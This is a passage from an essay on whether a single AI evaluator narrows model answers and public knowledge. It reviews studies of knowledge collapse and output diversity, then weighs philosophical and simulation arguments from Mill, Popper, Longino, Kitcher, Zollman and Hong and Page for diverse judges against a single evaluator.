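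Developers may be able to avoid some of this narrowing by reusing a base model's own correct solutions during training. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) presents a method for doing this. In tests on six mathematics benchmarks with two sizes of model, the method substantially reduced the loss of correct ways of reasoning.

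### Strict standards and wrong verdicts

A standard that allows any method can still reject good work if its answer key is wrong. In TheoPhysEval, the physics benchmark described earlier, agents could search the literature, write programs and choose their own methods, and Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers. GPT-6 Astra still lost marks at first because of the experts' mistakes in the answer key. A faulty key penalises a solver that is better than the key's author, much as LLM judges can underrate models stronger than themselves.

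The team could correct these verdicts because the experts were available and could redo the calculations. It also found two questions with incompletely specified conventions, and widened the answer key to accept the agents' choices. An automatic training run would have continued without these corrections.

A proof checker is stricter than a physics answer key, but it is unusually open to new methods because it doesn't require a reference solution. Chandra and colleagues cite a recent case in which AI proved the "dying percolation conjecture", with a version of the proof in Lean. The conjecture concerns an endless grid whose links are open or blocked at random. When open links are common enough, they form an infinite connected cluster. According to the conjecture, no such cluster exists exactly at the threshold in two or more dimensions. Lean could check the proof even though nobody had an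 earlier complete proof to use as a key.

A wrong or incomplete proof is also easier to repair under this standard. Lean identifies the step that fails, and the author can supply what is missing and run the check again.

An evaluator can accept many methods without making a model use them. When Kirsten and colleagues asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. Lean would accept Euclid's proof every time, and would accept the others if someone formalised them.

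A standard is narrow, whether or not it is strict, if it checks for features that valid methods need not share, such as a familiar layout or a resemblance to the reference solution. It is also narrow in practice if nobody can correct its mistakes. Being able to correct them matters most in training, where a wrong verdict changes the model as well as its score. Developers who keep earlier versions may be able to undo some of the damage. For example, Zhou and Li blended part of an earlier version of their Countdown model into the final one, and the share of valid solutions it found rose from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy.

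## Whether narrower AI answers narrow public knowledge

Narrow AI answers do not narrow public knowledge on their own. If a model gives only Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, the other proofs are still in libraries. Public knowledge narrows only if the answers cover less than people could find elsewhere, people adopt them, and people's own writing and research then become more alike. If later models and evaluators learn from that writing, the process can repeat. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

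### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they believe is available and useful. Beliefs matter because a document in an archive is useless if nobody thinks it is worth the trip to read it.

Peterson's simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people pays for a sample from the whole curve, pays less for an AI sample from only the middle, or does nothing. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the true curve, so rare ideas become more valuable as others neglect them. People don't know in advance what a sample will be worth, but they can all see what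 earlier samples earned.

The distance between public knowledge p and the true curve q is

H(p, q) = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)

which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones. It was 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price.

These figures depend heavily on two assumptions. In the default version, the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, which is over 40% of the curve. When it omits only what is more than two standard deviations away, the effect is minimal. The default version also replaces the population every ten rounds, and each new generation takes existing public knowledge as the full range of knowledge. Without this turnover, the public loses some rare ideas, but the loss does not grow. Peterson suggests that a "generation"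 could also be one step in a chain of AI systems, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited Wikipedia pages.

People in the simulation can also protect themselves. If they learn quickly that rare knowledge is valuable, they keep seeking it even when the AI is much cheaper. So whether collapse happens depends on how much real AI systems leave out and on whether people notice.

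Public knowledge could shrink even if AI answers were not narrow. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), AI gives people accurate advice about their own situations, so they put less effort into learning. That effort also produced knowledge for everyone else. In the model, general knowledge eventually vanishes if people cut back on learning readily enough and the advice is accurate enough. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the main result depends on how readily people cut back, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar do not measure, and that the model assumes AI cannot create general knowledge. The AI proof of the dying percolation conjecture, described earlier, is a counterexample to that assumption.

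### What models leave out

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims models make about the world. They put 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop, to 27 models. An LLM split the responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that had the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, the diversity score is

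exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common claims score 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is about 1.2.

Diversity generally rose between late 2022 and 2025 in three of the four model families, all except Alibaba's Qwen. This is evidence against a progressive collapse, at least in the models themselves. But every model was less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the search results. Models became more diverse when they could draw on web pages, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries in one comparison, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language.

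The gap is easier to interpret for the public as a whole than for an individual reader, since few people read 40 web pages about democracy. The score counts both true and false claims, so errors could account for some of the web's lead.

The gap is much larger for arguments. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by five models with 1,039 essays people wrote for 195 New York Times debates. Of the people's main arguments, 65.3% had no close match in the same debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or how hygiene differs between cultures.

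The contrast is probably exaggerated. The newspaper invited its contributors, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to choose people who will disagree. The comparison also used one representative argument per model, which leaves out each model's less typical essays. Still, when the team asked the models for essays as different as possible, each model recovered only about half of the human arguments. All five together recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made, which fits Peterson's description of losing the tails.

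### People who write with AI

AI can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. Lee's (2026) Korean overview of the research, *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, describes an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser asked 293 writers for short stories. Raters judged the stories of writers who could get up to five ideas from an AI to be 8.1% more novel than those of writers who worked alone. But the AI-assisted stories resembled one another more, by about a tenth of the range of similarity found among the unaided stories. Each writer therefore has good reason to accept the AI's ideas, even though this makes the stories less varied as a collection.

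Other experiments also suggest that using AI makes people's work more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The increase was larger when the task restricted what people could write about, and there were some signs that it continued after people stopped using the AI.

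Much of the change may be in style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), a set of studies covering more than 880,000 texts, found that models kept the core content when they rewrote a text but reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that variability also dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared. A plainer style can carry the same knowledge, so this is weak evidence of knowledge collapse. Rewriting does remove some information, though, since the researchers found it harder to infer a writer's personal traits from the edited text.

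AI suggestions can change opinions too. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (Liu Xia, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly instructed an autocomplete tool to favour or oppose social media. The tool influenced what people wrote, and still affected their opinions when they were surveyed weeks later. This is good evidence that people adopt what a model suggests, but that alone does not narrow public opinion, because two tools with opposite slants would push their users apart. Opinions converge only if most people receive similar suggestions, as in another study Liu describes, where autocomplete made Indian participants' writing sound more American.

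### Scientists who use AI

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett have warned of two kinds of monoculture in science, which *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) summarises. In a monoculture of knowers, scientists bring too few standpoints to their work. In a monoculture of knowing, they rely on too few methods, because AI tools favour quantitative work that is easy to scale up. Messeri and Crockett also describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are exploring every hypothesis but are exploring only those that suit their tools. For example, a team could test thousands of patterns in medical records to learn why patients stop taking a drug, and miss a reason that patients would have mentioned in an interview.

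The largest study of research topics found a contrast similar to the one among story writers. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied and a 22% fall in scientists' engagement with one another's work.

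Chatbot evaluators cannot have had much to do with most of this narrowing. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, according to Physics World, which means that much of the AI in them was older and more specialised. Researchers who already preferred topics with plenty of data may also have been the most likely to adopt AI, in which case the tools would not be the whole cause.

AI can also draw scientists towards neglected subjects. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins, including many whose structures nobody had determined by experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins without a previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known, but found no such shift yet in early drug development. AlphaFold supplied missing information, whereas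 a tool that needs large datasets will tend to attract researchers to subjects that already have them.

Fazelpour and colleagues used a simulation to study when a loss of diversity does harm. In the main version, 100 researchers each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to tackle a problem, such as whether to use a particular animal to test a drug. The value of each decision depends on some of the others. Researchers can experiment, copy a successful neighbour or ask an AI, which advises on ten of the decisions. The simplest AI advises everyone to copy the choices of whichever researcher is currently doing best.

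This uniform advice reduced the diversity of approaches by an average of 25%. It still improved results when the AI's half of the problem was largely separate from the rest and researchers consulted the AI in moderation, especially when they had little expertise of their own. Otherwise, they tended to settle too early on a mediocre approach or waste time on advice that did not fit their other decisions.

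Choosing at random among the approaches of the top tenth of researchers helped only when the problem divided neatly into parts. Advice tailored to each researcher helped with a wider range of problems, and at low rates of use it preserved diversity or slightly increased it. But the tailored advice relied on knowing which single change would help each researcher most, and real tools have far less information. The results changed little when the advice was sometimes wrong.

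### Models that learn from the results

If writing becomes more alike, models trained on it may narrow further. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) notes that repeatedly training a model on its own output can improve it while narrowing what it does. In the harmful form, which researchers call model collapse, the model first loses rare material and may eventually produce text that has little to do with the original data.

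Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist knowledge collapse better than one. They took a fixed amount of Wikipedia text and either trained one model on all of it or divided it at random among two, four or 16 copies of the same model. Each group then wrote new text, which they pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the group's members for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages held back for testing. Perplexity is lower when a model is better at predicting the text.

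The single model started best but deteriorated quickly. It had the best average only over the first two or three rounds, depending on the type of model. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the best average. The group of 16 started worst, because each model had so little text to learn from, but it improved. With larger models, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round reduced the deterioration, especially for the single model, but hardly changed which number of models was best.

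Hodel and West attribute this partly to differences between the models. Text that is of no use to the model that generated it may still help a model trained on other sources. Dividing the text also leaves each model with less of it to train on, which helps once the text is bad. Their checks suggest that neither the amount of text nor the number of models fully explains the result.

The experiment gives a reason to expect that a single model's early lead can reverse if models keep learning from one another's output, but it does not support a recommendation for four AI companies, or for 16. The models had 125 million to 350 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the largest commercial models probably have trillions. Hodel and West accept that they cannot test an ecosystem of that size. Their models also began with separate shares of the text, whereas real companies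 train on much of the same internet, so ten companies' models may be far less varied than ten independent ones. The experiment had no customers to abandon a bad model, no editors to reject bad text and no evaluators. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia, and a model can get a good (low) score while losing a minority opinion.

Keeping AI-written text out of the training data would not entirely solve the problem. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article without its help. A detector would correctly classify the article as human writing, even though the list came from ChatGPT. People also copied one another's lists before AI, but producing as many articles cost more then.

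Evaluators' judgements could narrow in the same way. As AI-written text becomes more familiar, typicality bias may lead raters to prefer it more, and reward models trained on their ratings would learn that preference. This is plausible, but showing that it has happened would require ratings from before and after people grew used to chatbots.

### Why culture may stay varied

People have reasons to differ from one another. Liu reports that Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist, thinks globalisation has reduced the number of languages while new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. Some writers now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like a chatbot, so that readers won't think a machine wrote their work. This resembles the behaviour that prevents collapse in Peterson's model, where people look for rare ideas once common ones stop benefiting them.

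It is unclear how far this protects knowledge. Someone who removes the words a chatbot overuses from an essay may leave its argument unchanged. People in Peterson's model can see what a rare idea is worth, but a reader who has never come across an argument has no reason to look for it. New subcultures can also grow while old knowledge, such as the medicinal uses of local plants, disappears.

Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different reason for optimism. When AI makes knowledge within each field more uniform, that knowledge may become easier to combine with knowledge from other fields. A biologist might more readily borrow an idea from economics if every economist explained it the same way. Ghafouri thinks whether this happens depends on how people use AI, since those who simply accept its answers will not make the new combinations.

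### Evaluation or wide use

Narrowing can come from many people using the same model or from companies training different models against the same evaluator. These causes are easy to confuse because both make writing more alike. If everyone asks the same model for story ideas, their stories will tend to converge, however many evaluators helped to train it. Spreading users across more models addresses this problem. But if those models were trained against the same evaluator, a reader who switches between them may still find the same arguments, which is a problem that adding independent evaluators addresses.

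Most of the evidence about people concerns wide use of AI rather than how evaluators shape it. The story writers drew on a common source of ideas, but the experiment did not test how evaluators had shaped that source. Peterson assumes that AI leaves out rare ideas, whatever the reason.

The case against evaluators rests more on studies of the models. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) says that research has most consistently identified post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, as the main cause of narrower output. But post-training includes more than evaluation, and some of the models discussed earlier lost most of their variety while learning to imitate examples.

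*Argument Collapse* provides more direct evidence. It tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models and LLM judges, on essays. All six tended to prefer essays with a common main argument over essays with a unique one, in 59% to 75% of debates. When a person and a model made the same argument, five of the six preferred the model's essay in at least 89% of debates. The common arguments may have been better, and the study did not set out to establish which arguments were right. But a developer who used these evaluators for rewards would train models away from the arguments that only one person thought of.

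To distinguish the two causes, researchers could train copies of one model against different evaluators, give each copy to a separate group of writers, and compare each group's range of arguments with that of people who wrote without AI.

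## Arguments that the search for truth needs diverse judges

A narrower range of answers harms public knowledge only if the missing answers would have helped people find or understand the truth. Condorcet's theorem supports using many judges because independent errors tend to cancel out. Other arguments rely on how people who think differently can help one another, such as by noticing a bad assumption or pursuing a theory that everyone else has dropped. Nearly all of these arguments are older than language models, and some support variety among the people who propose answers but not among those who judge them.

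### Mill's case against silencing opinions

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that nobody should suppress an opinion, whether by law or by social pressure. His first reason is that the opinion may be true. The people who want to suppress it think it is false, but they could be mistaken, as every earlier age has been about something. If they suppress it, they decide the question for everyone else "without allowing them to hear what can be said on the contrary side". Mill calls this an assumption of infallibility, a term he does not apply to merely feeling certain.

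Mill anticipates the objection that people have to act on beliefs that might be wrong. Governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgements, and nobody thinks the risk of error should stop them. By the same reasoning, they should be allowed to ban an opinion that they have good reason to think false and harmful. Mill answers that people are entitled to act on a belief because critics have had every chance to refute it and have failed, and that a ban on criticism takes away this entitlement.

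By this test, an evaluator can penalise a medical chatbot for recommending a discredited cancer treatment without assuming it is infallible. It would fail if it also penalised models for reporting new evidence for the treatment and no researcher could get the rubric changed. A low mark is milder than a ban, since anyone can still publish the rejected answer. But training on low marks can make most models stop giving that answer, and people who rely on those models may never hear it.

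The argument therefore requires that critics be able to challenge an evaluator and sometimes win. It does not require several evaluators, although they would help, because an evaluator may dismiss good appeals against its own verdicts.

Free discussion might also fail to favour the truth. The hope that it will is now called the marketplace of ideas. John Milton wrote in 1644 that truth would prevail "in a free and open encounter", and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court compared free speech to free trade in a 1919 dissent. But markets supply what people want, and people may want falsehoods that flatter them. If users could choose their chatbot's evaluator, many might choose one that shared their politics.

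Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, and thought truth's only real advantage was that people tend to rediscover it. He also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and expected it to benefit the calmer bystanders who hear both sides. A market in which each user hears only from an evaluator they already agree with would have few such bystanders.

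### True beliefs that nobody contests

Mill next supposes that the suppressed opinion is false. Even then, he says, people who never hear a true belief challenged forget the reasons for it: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Eventually they also lose much of the belief's meaning. His example is Christians who sincerely praise the command to give away their cloak but follow custom instead.

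This seems too demanding. Most people could not defend the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun against a determined sceptic, and they lose little by trusting astronomers. Mill considers the suggestion that only experts need to know the objections, and replies that experts must still hear them to answer them. That is a good reason to keep discussion open among experts, but it does not show that everybody else needs to take part.

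Mill himself limits this argument. In mathematics, he says, there are no arguments for the wrong side, so students need only learn the proofs. He also expects more questions to be settled as knowledge improves. He does not want people to keep believing errors for the sake of debate, but he would like teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, as Socrates did by questioning people who thought they understood a subject. A chatbot could be that substitute, although Mill thought students should hear an argument from someone who believes it.

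The argument concerns what readers hear, so a single evaluator could satisfy it by rewarding answers that explain the best opposing case.

Mill thought that, most commonly, two conflicting opinions each contain part of the truth. Historians who trace the First World War to the decisions of July 1914 and those who trace it to the system of alliances may each be partly right. A single rubric could reward both explanations, but only if its writers had heard of both and taken them seriously.

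### Popper and Longino on objectivity

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that the objectivity of science comes from scientists criticising one another's work, not from their being impartial. Scientists have prejudices like anyone else, and they cannot see all of their own. People who do not share those prejudices can find the mistakes they cause, provided that claims and experiments are public enough to check. Popper imagines Robinson Crusoe building a laboratory on his island and writing papers that happen to match the results of science elsewhere. Even if Crusoe's results are all true, they lack this objectivity because nobody else has checked them.

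The American philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that an observation supports a theory only with the help of background assumptions. Anthropologists who believed that men's hunting drove human evolution saw chipped stones as hunting tools. Others, who gave more weight to women's gathering, saw the same stones as tools for preparing plants. If every anthropologist had shared the first assumption, the stones would have seemed to confirm it, and nobody would have had a reason to question it. Critics who agree about everything important will therefore miss some errors, however careful they are.

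Longino sets four conditions for effective criticism. A community must have recognised forums where people can criticise one another's work. It must take up criticism, so that its beliefs change in response over time. It must have public standards that critics can appeal to. And its members must have equal intellectual authority, so that an argument succeeds because it is good and not because the person making it is powerful. Longino later called this "tempered" equality because people can still differ in expertise.

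If several LLM judges read one another's verdicts, write objections and then reconsider, they have a forum for criticism. Their developers can also publish the rubric, although the judges may reward things that are not in it, such as familiar wording. Learning from criticism is harder for the judges, because one that corrects a verdict after an objection will probably make the same mistake on the next answer unless somebody retrains it or rewrites its instructions. A judge may also change its verdict because the other judges outnumber it. Developers can let every judge speak equally often, but this does not help people whose views had little influence on how the judges were trained.

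Even a ring that met all four conditions could lack the differences between judges that make criticism useful. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones, and judges that share an assumption have no reason to object to it, however many rounds of discussion they hold. People with relevant experience, or a program that runs the experiment in question, would add more than another similar model.

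Longino's conditions may also seem too lenient towards bad critics. Tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and an open forum can give such doubts more attention than they deserve. Her defenders can reply that critics must respond to criticism too, so a company that repeats an objection after scientists have answered it has stopped contributing. This is a reasonable reply, but whoever decides that an objection has been answered may share the assumption it challenges.

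Some experimental evidence supports the value of argument. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which groups whose members disagreed did better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4. If a group voted, the 7 would often lose, but in a discussion one person can explain to the others why it matters.

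Fazelpour and Fleisher conclude that disagreement is useful even on questions with definite answers. It motivates each side to look for evidence and to examine the other side's reasons. Disagreement is also evidence itself, since a developer who learns that annotators often disagreed about a certain kind of post should have less confidence in a system trained on their labels. They add that diversity of background helps most with complex or uncertain tasks and may make little difference to routine ones.

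### Kitcher on dividing the work

Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on the less promising theory. Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. If all ten use method A, they have a 60% chance of success. If nine use it, the chance is 59%. A single chemist using method B has a 10% chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, moving one chemist to B raises the community's chance to 1 − 0.41 × 0.90, or 63%.

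Chemists who chose the more promising method would all choose A. Kitcher suggests that ambition can correct this. If ten chemists work on method A and are equally likely to get the credit, each has a 6% chance of it. A chemist working alone on B has about a 7% chance, even if a coin toss decides who gets the credit when both methods succeed.

Real scientists seldom know such probabilities, and a desire for credit can also draw them towards fashionable subjects. So Kitcher's model does not show that ambition divides scientific work well in practice. Its underlying point, that the best choice for one person may be a poor one if everyone makes it, is more secure.

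### Zollman on sharing less

In 2007, Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to argue that a community can become more reliable if its members share their results less freely.

Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. Three doctors know only that the new treatment cures either 60% or 40%. They start out 55%, 65% and 75% confident that it is better than the old one, and each uses whichever they think is better. In the first week, each gives the new treatment to five patients. By bad luck, each sees two recoveries and three failures.

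The odds that the new treatment is better rise by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4) with each recovery and fall by the same factor with each failure, so a recovery and a failure cancel out. Each doctor counts three more failures than recoveries if the doctors share their results, but only one more if they don't.

| Starting confidence | After all 15 results | After the doctor's own 5 results |
|---|---|---|
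| 55% | 27% | 45% |
| 65% | 35% | 55% |
| 75% | 47% | 67% |

With sharing, all three doctors fall below 50% and return to the old treatment. Using the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. Luck at least this bad (six or fewer recoveries among 15 patients) occurs about 9.5% of the time.

Without sharing, only the first doctor gives up. Suppose the other two carry on separately and each stops as soon as their confidence falls below 50%. One would stop if failures outnumbered recoveries by one among their further patients, and the other if they did so by two. When 60% of patients recover, the chance that failures ever outnumber recoveries by k is (0.4/0.6)^k. The chance that at least one doctor never stops is therefore 1 − (2/3) × (2/3)², or about 70%. That doctor will eventually have enough evidence to convince the others.

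Keeping results secret has drawbacks. If the new treatment had been worse, the doctors who carried on would have harmed more patients before finding out. When the early results are not misleading, sharing them helps everyone reach the right answer sooner.

The benefit also depends on the model's settings. If each doctor had treated 500 patients in the first round, the pooled results would almost certainly have favoured the better treatment, and there would have been no reason to hide them. In 2017, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested Zollman's model under more settings and found that sharing less helped only in a small range of cases where learning was difficult, such as when the two options were nearly equal and each person collected little data. Zollman had found that stubborn beliefs could protect a neglected option, as limited sharing does, but that combining the two could keep a community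 from agreeing for a very long time.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) defends a broader version of the idea. It reviews several families of models and concludes that groups reach better solutions when their members pursue different ones for a while before agreeing. Limited sharing, reluctance to copy others and even copying errors can all preserve this diversity. The main exceptions are groups whose members have conflicting interests and problems that one person can solve by trial and error, for which it is best to spread the solution quickly.

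Who shares with whom may also matter. In a simulation in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), groups did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge were neighbours, since this preserved variety across the whole network. But people with different abilities did best when mixed.

Experiments with people give mixed results. Smaldino and colleagues describe a game in which players combine ingredients into better and better potions. More than half of the partly connected groups escaped the game's dead ends, and none of the fully connected groups did. But in a large study of another complex task, fully connected groups performed best. Their members kept trying different solutions even though they could see one another's, and a follow-up study suggested that people avoid what their neighbours have already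 tried. Limits on sharing may matter more for AI systems that copy the best current answer than for people who deliberately try something else.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make a bolder claim, which they summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In one of their simulations, 2,000 points on a circle each have a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three step lengths between 1 and 20, and moves clockwise by one of them whenever this leads to a higher value. When no step helps, the next solver takes over from the same point. The group stops when no solver can reach a higher value.

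Teams of the ten best of 6,840 possible solvers reached an average value of 93.5, and teams of ten chosen at random reached 96.1. The best solvers tended to resemble one another, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem about groups like these. It makes four main assumptions about the pool of solvers:

- No solver ever replaces a solution with a worse one.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
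- For every solution except the best, some solver in the pool will change it.
- One solver has a higher average performance than any other.

Groups then form by random draws, in which the same solver can come up more than once. According to the theorem, with probability one there are a number N₁ and a larger number N such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group of the best N₁ from N randomly drawn solvers.

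*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example in which adding a different solver helps only if it can make an improvement the others can't. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, have the values ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The first solver can improve a to b and c to d, the second only b to c, and the third only a to b. The first solver has the highest average, but any number of copies of it will get stuck at b if they start from a. With the second solver's help, they can go from b to c and then to d. The third solver differs from the first but adds nothing, because the first can already improve a to b.

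### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Thompson argues that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because a solver can change a solution without improving it. If two solutions have the same value, one solver can replace the first with the second and another can switch it back, so the group never reaches the best one. The proof works if we also assume that no two solutions have equal value.

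Thompson's larger complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial. Suppose fifty throws of a die choose a group from six different solvers. The group will almost certainly include all six, and a group with all six always finds the best solution. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and only the fifty best solvers are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one, which sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares everybody in the pool with one member of it. An employer who has to choose 20 people from 1,000 applicants cannot hire copies of anyone, so the theorem gives no guidance.

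The simulation does not use such large groups, and Thompson reproduced its result. She attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity. As evidence, she built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019, arguing that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity. Thompson's data partly support him. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so a solver with steps of 1, 2 and 3 counts as completely different from one with steps of 3, 1 and 2. In the run whose solvers Thompson lists, the measure gives the ten best solvers a total of 120 and the ten random ones 131, out of a possible 135. But the ten best used only 10 different step lengths, while the random ten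 used 19 of the possible 20. A team with more step lengths has fewer places to get stuck, so variety could well explain the random team's success even though Hong and Page's measure barely registers it.

Another weakness, which is harder to answer, is that the values on the circle are random. A good solution therefore gives no clue to where a better one might be, and expertise is of little use. In one run, the best solver working alone scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. In later simulations, neighbouring solutions had similar values, as they do in many real problems, and teams of the best solvers beat diverse teams. Diverse teams could win again if the pool contained more kinds of solver. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's work and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of whether or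 when it does.

Romaniega also proves an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity, from assumptions that exclude copies and that he considers more realistic. Since either result follows from suitable assumptions, a developer can't use either theorem to decide which kind of team to choose. The four-solution example still supports a modest lesson, that a weaker solver is worth adding if it can make progress where the stronger ones get stuck, and not merely because it is different.

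### Many judges or many answerers

Hong and Page's solvers differ in how they search, but all agree on which of two solutions is better. Romaniega lists this among the assumptions and notes that political philosophers do not usually share it. In effect, one perfect evaluator scores every solution. The result therefore supports having many answerers, such as different models proposing proofs to one proof checker, but it does not support having many judges. If the evaluator were flawed, a more diverse team might even do more harm, because it would be better at finding bad answers that score well.

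Kitcher's argument also favours many answerers, since the chemists must agree on what would count as finding the structure. Zollman's is less clear-cut, because the doctors agree about whether a patient has recovered but decide separately whether the new treatment is worth pursuing. An AI developer is in a similar position after a new training method does badly on an early benchmark. If every developer follows the same benchmark and drops the method, nobody will learn whether the result was a fluke. Developers therefore have reason to rely on different evaluators while evidence is scarce, even if they will eventually accept a common test.

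Mill and Longino give better reasons for having many evaluators, because their arguments apply to mistakes in the standard itself. If a rubric rejects the right answer, producing more answers will not correct the rubric. Correcting it takes a critic who does not share the assumptions of the people who wrote it and has some way to get it changed. Such critics need not all issue their own verdicts, so a single evaluator with an independent appeals process could meet much of this need. People may also have a right to a say in the standard, whether or not their input makes verdicts more accurate, but that is a separate argument, about legitimacy.

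Most of these arguments weaken once a question is settled. When Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs a variety of search methods to find out whether the theorem is true, and the critics Longino calls for have little to add. Knowing that a question is settled is harder in the empirical sciences, so even a confident evaluator needs some way to reopen a case when new evidence appears, as it did for continental drift.

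Mill's argument about uncontested beliefs is the exception, because it applies most strongly once everyone agrees. But it requires only that people keep hearing the reasons for the accepted answer and the best case against it. An evaluator can reward explanations that include both and still mark incorrect answers as wrong.

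## Arguments for a single evaluator

A single evaluator has practical advantages, even though diverse judges may help people find the truth. Scores would be comparable, the same answer would always get the same mark, and people would know whom to blame for a bad verdict. Biases might be easier to find. Developers could not look for a more lenient judge, unsound claims would be less likely to get as much attention as sound ones, and one firm limit would apply to dangerous outputs. However, several of these advantages require only a shared standard or shared tests, which many evaluators could use.

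### Comparability, equal treatment and responsibility

Suppose one company reports that an outside tester gave its model 85% for medical accuracy, and a rival reports 80% from a different tester. A hospital can't tell which model is better, because the testers may have asked different questions or graded more or less strictly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found AI auditors lack shared standards and tools. A single evaluator would solve the hospital's problem, but so would having every evaluator test every model. If the evaluators' rankings disagreed, the hospital would learn that the choice depends on how one measures accuracy, which a single score would hide. Comparable scores can also be wrong, as the PHYBench rankings were before physicists corrected the test.

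Equal treatment is a better argument for a single evaluator. If two students give the same answer to different graders, one may pass and the other fail through bad luck. But a single evaluator can apply one rule to everyone and still mark down the same people every time, such as those who write in a particular dialect. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a hiring algorithm can pass the usual tests of fairness between groups and still persistently misjudge the same individuals.

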